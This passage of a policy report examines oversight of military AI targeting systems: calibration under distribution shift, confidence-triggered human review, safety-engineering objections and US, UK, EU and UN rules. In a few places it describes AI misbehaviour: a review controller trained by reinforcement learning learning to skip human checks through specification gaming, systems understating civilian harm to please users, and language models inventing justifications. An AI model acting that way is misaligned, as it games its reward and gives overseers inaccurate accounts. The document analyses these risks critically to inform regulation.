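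The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. This assumption fails in war because seasons change, armies move and opponents hide. Weighted conformal prediction, one way to correct for this, counts some calibration images more than others. If snow appears in 10% of the calibration images and 50% of the new ones, each snowy calibration image counts five times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.56 times as much.

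With the correct weights, the guarantee holds again only if two conditions are met. The calibration set must contain some snowy images, since no weight can make up for having none. The relationship between how an object looks and what it is must also stay the same. If the enemy sets out dummy tanks, an image that would once have shown a tank may now show a dummy, and reweighting old images cannot correct that.

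The weights are also hard to estimate. Hore and colleagues point out that estimating them requires comparing how common each kind of input is in the old and new data, which is difficult when each input has many features. For gradual change, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a simpler method that gives more weight to recent examples. Its guarantee weakens as the change gets larger, so it is better suited to a gradual change of season than to a surprise attack in new terrain.

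The most reliable fix is to collect and label new images and calibrate again. If accuracy is near 90%, about 400 labelled images would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. Labelling that many is manageable for trucks on a road that soldiers can visit, but it may be impossible behind enemy lines, where nobody can check which vehicles were real.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

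A system abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of answering. The usual rule is to refer the cases with the lowest confidence. This works only if errors are concentrated among those cases, as they were in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clear images and gets 840 right. It refers the 100 labels with the lowest confidence, of which 60 are wrong. Of the 900 labels it keeps, 800 are right, so its accuracy rises from 84% to 89%. Now suppose cloud reduces accuracy to 34% and confidence no longer distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. About 66 of the 100 labels it refers are wrong, but so are about 594 of the 900 it keeps, so its accuracy is still 34%.

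Lehmann and colleagues found much the same pattern. As conditions worsened, the benefit of referring the least confident 10% of images shrank to almost nothing, and for the most overconfident models it became slightly negative. A minimum confidence threshold might not have caught the errors either, because the models were more than 90% confident in many of their wrong answers.

A better trigger may be whether the image differs from those the model was trained on. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* describes TARDIS, which detects such satellite images by examining the model's internal features. Speed also matters, because a warning is useless after the strike. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares how fast and how well three detection tools work.

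Such a tool could stop a detector from assigning confident labels to objects seen through thick cloud. It would probably be less effective against a good decoy, because a good decoy is meant to look familiar.

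## Proposals for requirements: review triggered by confidence, safety engineering and legal duties

A confidence score that reliably marked doubtful cases would still protect people only if someone were required to act on it. Proposals to require this range from software that determines when a person must check a target to laws and treaties.

### Letting confidence decide who checks

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, of the US Army War College, write in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that in a large war, software scanning satellite images could find thousands of possible targets within seconds, each of which would then wait for an analyst. They propose a controller, a program that sets how much human checking each target gets, based on the classifier's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance. Both run from 0 to 100, and the commander sets the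 risk tolerance with a dial.

| Human involvement | Detection | Choice of weapon | Risk to civilians and friendly forces | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Person verifies | Person verifies | Person verifies | Person |
| Moderate | Person verifies if confidence misses a strict threshold | Software | Person verifies if the assessment misses a strict threshold | Person |
| Minimum | Software | Software | Software | Person |

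The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. This avoids an abrupt change in oversight when confidence moves by a single point. In the paper's example, confidence is 66, which counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and risk tolerance is 33, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate". The controller then works as follows:

1. It finds the rules that apply, one for each combination of categories. Here there are four.
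2. It multiplies the two memberships to weight each rule, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. It looks up the involvement each rule demands: 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. Suppose the four values are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5.
4. It averages them: 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

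Lowrance and colleagues report no test of the controller and leave experiments for future work. The main weakness is that they treat the classifier's confidence as the probability that it is right. In the experiments on satellite images, classifiers' confidence stayed high under cloud while their accuracy fell sharply.

Suppose a commander sets risk tolerance to "moderate", and a detector working in cloudy conditions reports 95% confidence in 1,000 detections, of which only 600 are right. Under the rules above, the controller chooses minimum involvement because the reported confidence is high. This skips the analyst's review, so all 400 errors reach the authorising officer. If the officer rejects 30% of them, 280 get through. If the detector had reported 60% confidence, matching its actual accuracy, the controller would have sent every image to an analyst first. If the analyst caught 80%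 of the errors and the officer caught 30% of the rest, only 56 would get through.

Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to turn the dial down near civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. That makes sense, but commanders could also turn it up because they want more targets. The paper treats a missed target as a worse error than a false detection. That may be right for tanks in open country, but the nine-to-one weighting in the earlier examples treats a false detection as worse.

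A suggested extension would train the controller by reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever a person had to correct one of its decisions. This could make matters worse. If reviewers accept most wrong labels, the controller would receive few penalties for skipping checks and would learn to skip more of them. This would be specification gaming of the kind alignment researchers study, because the penalty would depend on corrections rather than errors.

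Review triggered by confidence could have caught some of the low-scoring civilians whom officers added to Lavender's list, if the commander had kept risk tolerance low. It would have missed the school in Minab, because its label came from a database entry with no confidence score.

### Requirements for decision support

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, put more weight on the people around the software. They suggest that commanders ask three questions before using a decision support system:

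- **Scope:** is it clear what the system should and should not do?
- **Data:** do the training data support its conclusions?
- **Human-machine interaction:** do operators understand the output, and what can they and the system do together?

The question about scope rules out more uses than it may seem to. A model that finds flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, and a language model sold as an all-purpose assistant has no clear boundary within which anyone could test it. The question about data counts against predicting uprisings, because there are at most hundreds of past examples to learn from and people's opinions do not follow physical laws the way weather does.

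Probasco and colleagues recommend changing how systems word their output. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". A commander can then ask whether those cases resembled the present one and how many there were, since a rate based on only ten cases deserves little trust.

They make five recommendations:

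1. Set criteria for when a unit may use the system, and stop using it when conditions change.
2. Train operators and require them to qualify, with examinations for systems involved in lethal decisions.
3. Certify each unit frequently or continuously, and log how well the system performs.
4. Appoint an AI safety officer in each unit.
5. Record incidents and share at least some of them publicly.

The fifth could have helped with Patriot in 2003, when a battery in Jordan had trouble with false tracks but nobody told the units in Kuwait. None of the five would have stopped Xinjiang's policing platform, where well-trained operators could have applied the same criteria more efficiently.

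In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways use more of the vocabulary of alignment research. They warn that a system might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or understate civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments with advanced AI models, but the memo documents no military case. The second fault applies mainly to language models, since a classifier that labels trucks does not tailor its labels to what users want to hear.

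Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon hold a named person accountable for each engagement, fund research into reliability and security, set standards for the systems it buys, and train operators, commanders and technical staff. The research would include scalable oversight and tests on simulated battlefields under time pressure. The accountability rules would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage, which is the opposite of the War College design.

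That would take a lot of staff time but would not be impossible. If each target took ten minutes at each of four stages, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take about 670 hours, or more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about four times the size of the team in the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven exercises, but far smaller than the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The memo also proposes that systems keep readable records of their reasoning. These records would help investigators only if they showed how the system actually reached its answer. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models invented justifications, and other work in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. For a plain classifier, a log like the one suggested earlier for Maven's detections would be more useful.

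Careful review at every stage would have ruled out the 20-second checks that Lavender's users described, but it would not have corrected the loose definition of "Hamas operative" if reviewers had used it too.

### The safety-engineering objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation before joining OpenAI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that armed forces already have better methods than AI companies offer. In safety engineering, society first decides how much harm it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit before anyone uses it.

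Their evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have borrowed the term without that limit and test general abilities instead of a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not "vehicles" in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles is no evidence that a model can identify a missile launcher.

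Engineers often express the limits as safety integrity levels, which state how often a safety function may fail when needed. The first two columns below come from Khlaaf and West. The third shows how many tests in a row a safety function would have to pass for 95% confidence that it meets the looser end of each level.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
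| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

The third column follows from (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, where p is the chance of failure and n the number of tests.

Commanders often present human review as the safety function that catches a classifier's mistakes. By this standard, a reviewer who rejects 30% of wrong nominations fails 70% of the time, short of even the lowest level, which requires catching at least 90%. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch would make the 29 tests for that level quick to run.

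Khlaaf and West object that alignment vocabulary focuses on whether a system has the right aims, when a system with the right aims can still kill people by failing. They say it also encourages people to discuss hypothetical intentions instead of measured error rates. In an August 2026 interview about AI Now's report with Airwars, Khlaaf added that such language lets companies shift responsibility from themselves to the software. She made the same case in November, when she pointed Wired's readers to the established field of risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute.

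The objection is convincing for Maven's detectors, which were mostly wrong in Ukraine before retraining. Seeing that such a detector is unfit to choose targets there doesn't require a theory of machine intentions. The objection is less convincing as a reason to drop the idea of specification. Safety engineers themselves distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its safety specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose without unacceptable risk. Lavender's training labels raised a problem of validation, and "specification" is a newer term for much the same problem.

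Safety engineering is harder in war because a measured failure rate holds only in the environment where engineers measured it, and an enemy will try to change that environment. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to excuse a classifier merely because people make mistakes too. But if an army will attack anyway, a commander choosing between analysts and software still needs to know which would kill fewer civilians.

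A mandatory limit on the failure rate, with tests in new terrain, would have kept the early detectors from proposing targets in Ukraine's snow. These requirements would not have helped Ms T, whom Xinjiang's platform flagged for receiving calls from abroad, because the platform had not malfunctioned.

### Alignment applied to weapons

Alignment vocabulary can also support caution. In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), the US Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind applies a popular book on alignment to autonomous weapons. Zeskind's best argument is that a commander's intent can change with a single phone call or email, and programmers would have to turn each change into code and test it before the next one arrived. A classifier has a similar problem, since a ceasefire can make a correctly identified tank an unlawful target without changing how it looks.

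Zeskind also doubts that anyone can reduce the law of war to numbers. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and that advantage can differ between two attacks that look identical on the battlefield.

Zeskind's argument about reinforcement learning is weaker. This kind of training needs many failures, and Zeskind warns that for a weapon these could mean dead civilians. Developers can let a system fail in simulation instead, though it may then do worse in the real world. As far as anyone knows, most of the classifiers in Gaza, Ukraine and police work also learn from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

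### Is "AI" the right thing to regulate?

Wood and colleagues argue against regulating "AI" as such, even within the military. The term covers face recognition, supply planning, drone guidance and much else, and an objection to one system may not apply to another. They want rules to name the type of system and its use.

A definition can also be too narrow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) would require extra oversight for systems that meet two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as failure in unfamiliar conditions, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. These criteria would cover both Maven and Lavender, whatever their owners called them, but not Patriot's hand-written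 rules or the database that listed a school as part of a naval base.

Regulating the use would cover all four. A rule could require recent evidence for every proposed target, whether the proposal came from a neural network, a list of rules or an analyst. Some requirements, such as retesting a detector in new terrain, would still apply only to particular technologies.

### What the law required in late 2026

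The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must also pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt.

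Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not cover decision support. This is true of separate software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to people. The boundary is less clear for a weapon with such software built in, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying targets and cueing them to an operator. The directive could therefore cover a classifier built into a missile system but not the same classifier in an analyst's software. Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", since a person who approves every recommendation adds little. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

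The law of war still applies to decision support, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but the directive's testing and approval requirements do not. Those requirements could have addressed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, if officials had acted on the test results. They would not have covered a list like Lavender's, because it reached officers as a recommendation.

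Congress may fill part of the gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would maintain a store of reports on failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not prohibit using it to choose nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

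The draft drew partly on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep human authority over lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe the proposal in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

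The records would have helped after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, when the US military could not tell whether Maven had proposed the target. They would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a complete record would have shown the same outdated label. The testing rules need staff to enforce them, but the Pentagon has asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds.

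Britain's rules cover more systems but have less legal force. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the armed forces, including decision support. It sets requirements from planning and data collection to testing and use, and major parts of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. It is an internal policy rather than an act of Parliament, so the ministry largely enforces it itself. Its testing requirements could have exposed a detector that failed in snow, but it would probably have missed an old database entry, because the policy covers AI and a person had typed the entry in.

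The EU AI Act has legal force but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* warns that language models are already contributing to deaths in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran without adequate governance. For police and other civilian users, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted faces, but not one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match does most harm. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

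Having two people check a match is a weaker safeguard if both compare the same photographs, because the same resemblance can mislead them both. The EU's two-person rule might have stopped a match based on a careless glance at a blurred picture, but could easily have missed the error when London's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother. Detroit's rule that police need independent evidence before a line-up is better suited to lookalikes.

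International rules are further off. In June 2026, governments and other groups met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations to states for the occasion, drawing partly on the group's research into Israel's digital tools in Gaza. These talks cover military AI broadly, so they could address target lists like Lavender's. A separate UN process, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concerns autonomous weapons, and its expert group was due to report to a review conference in November. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets without a person would not cover Lavender or the Minab strike, because people gave the final approval in both cases.
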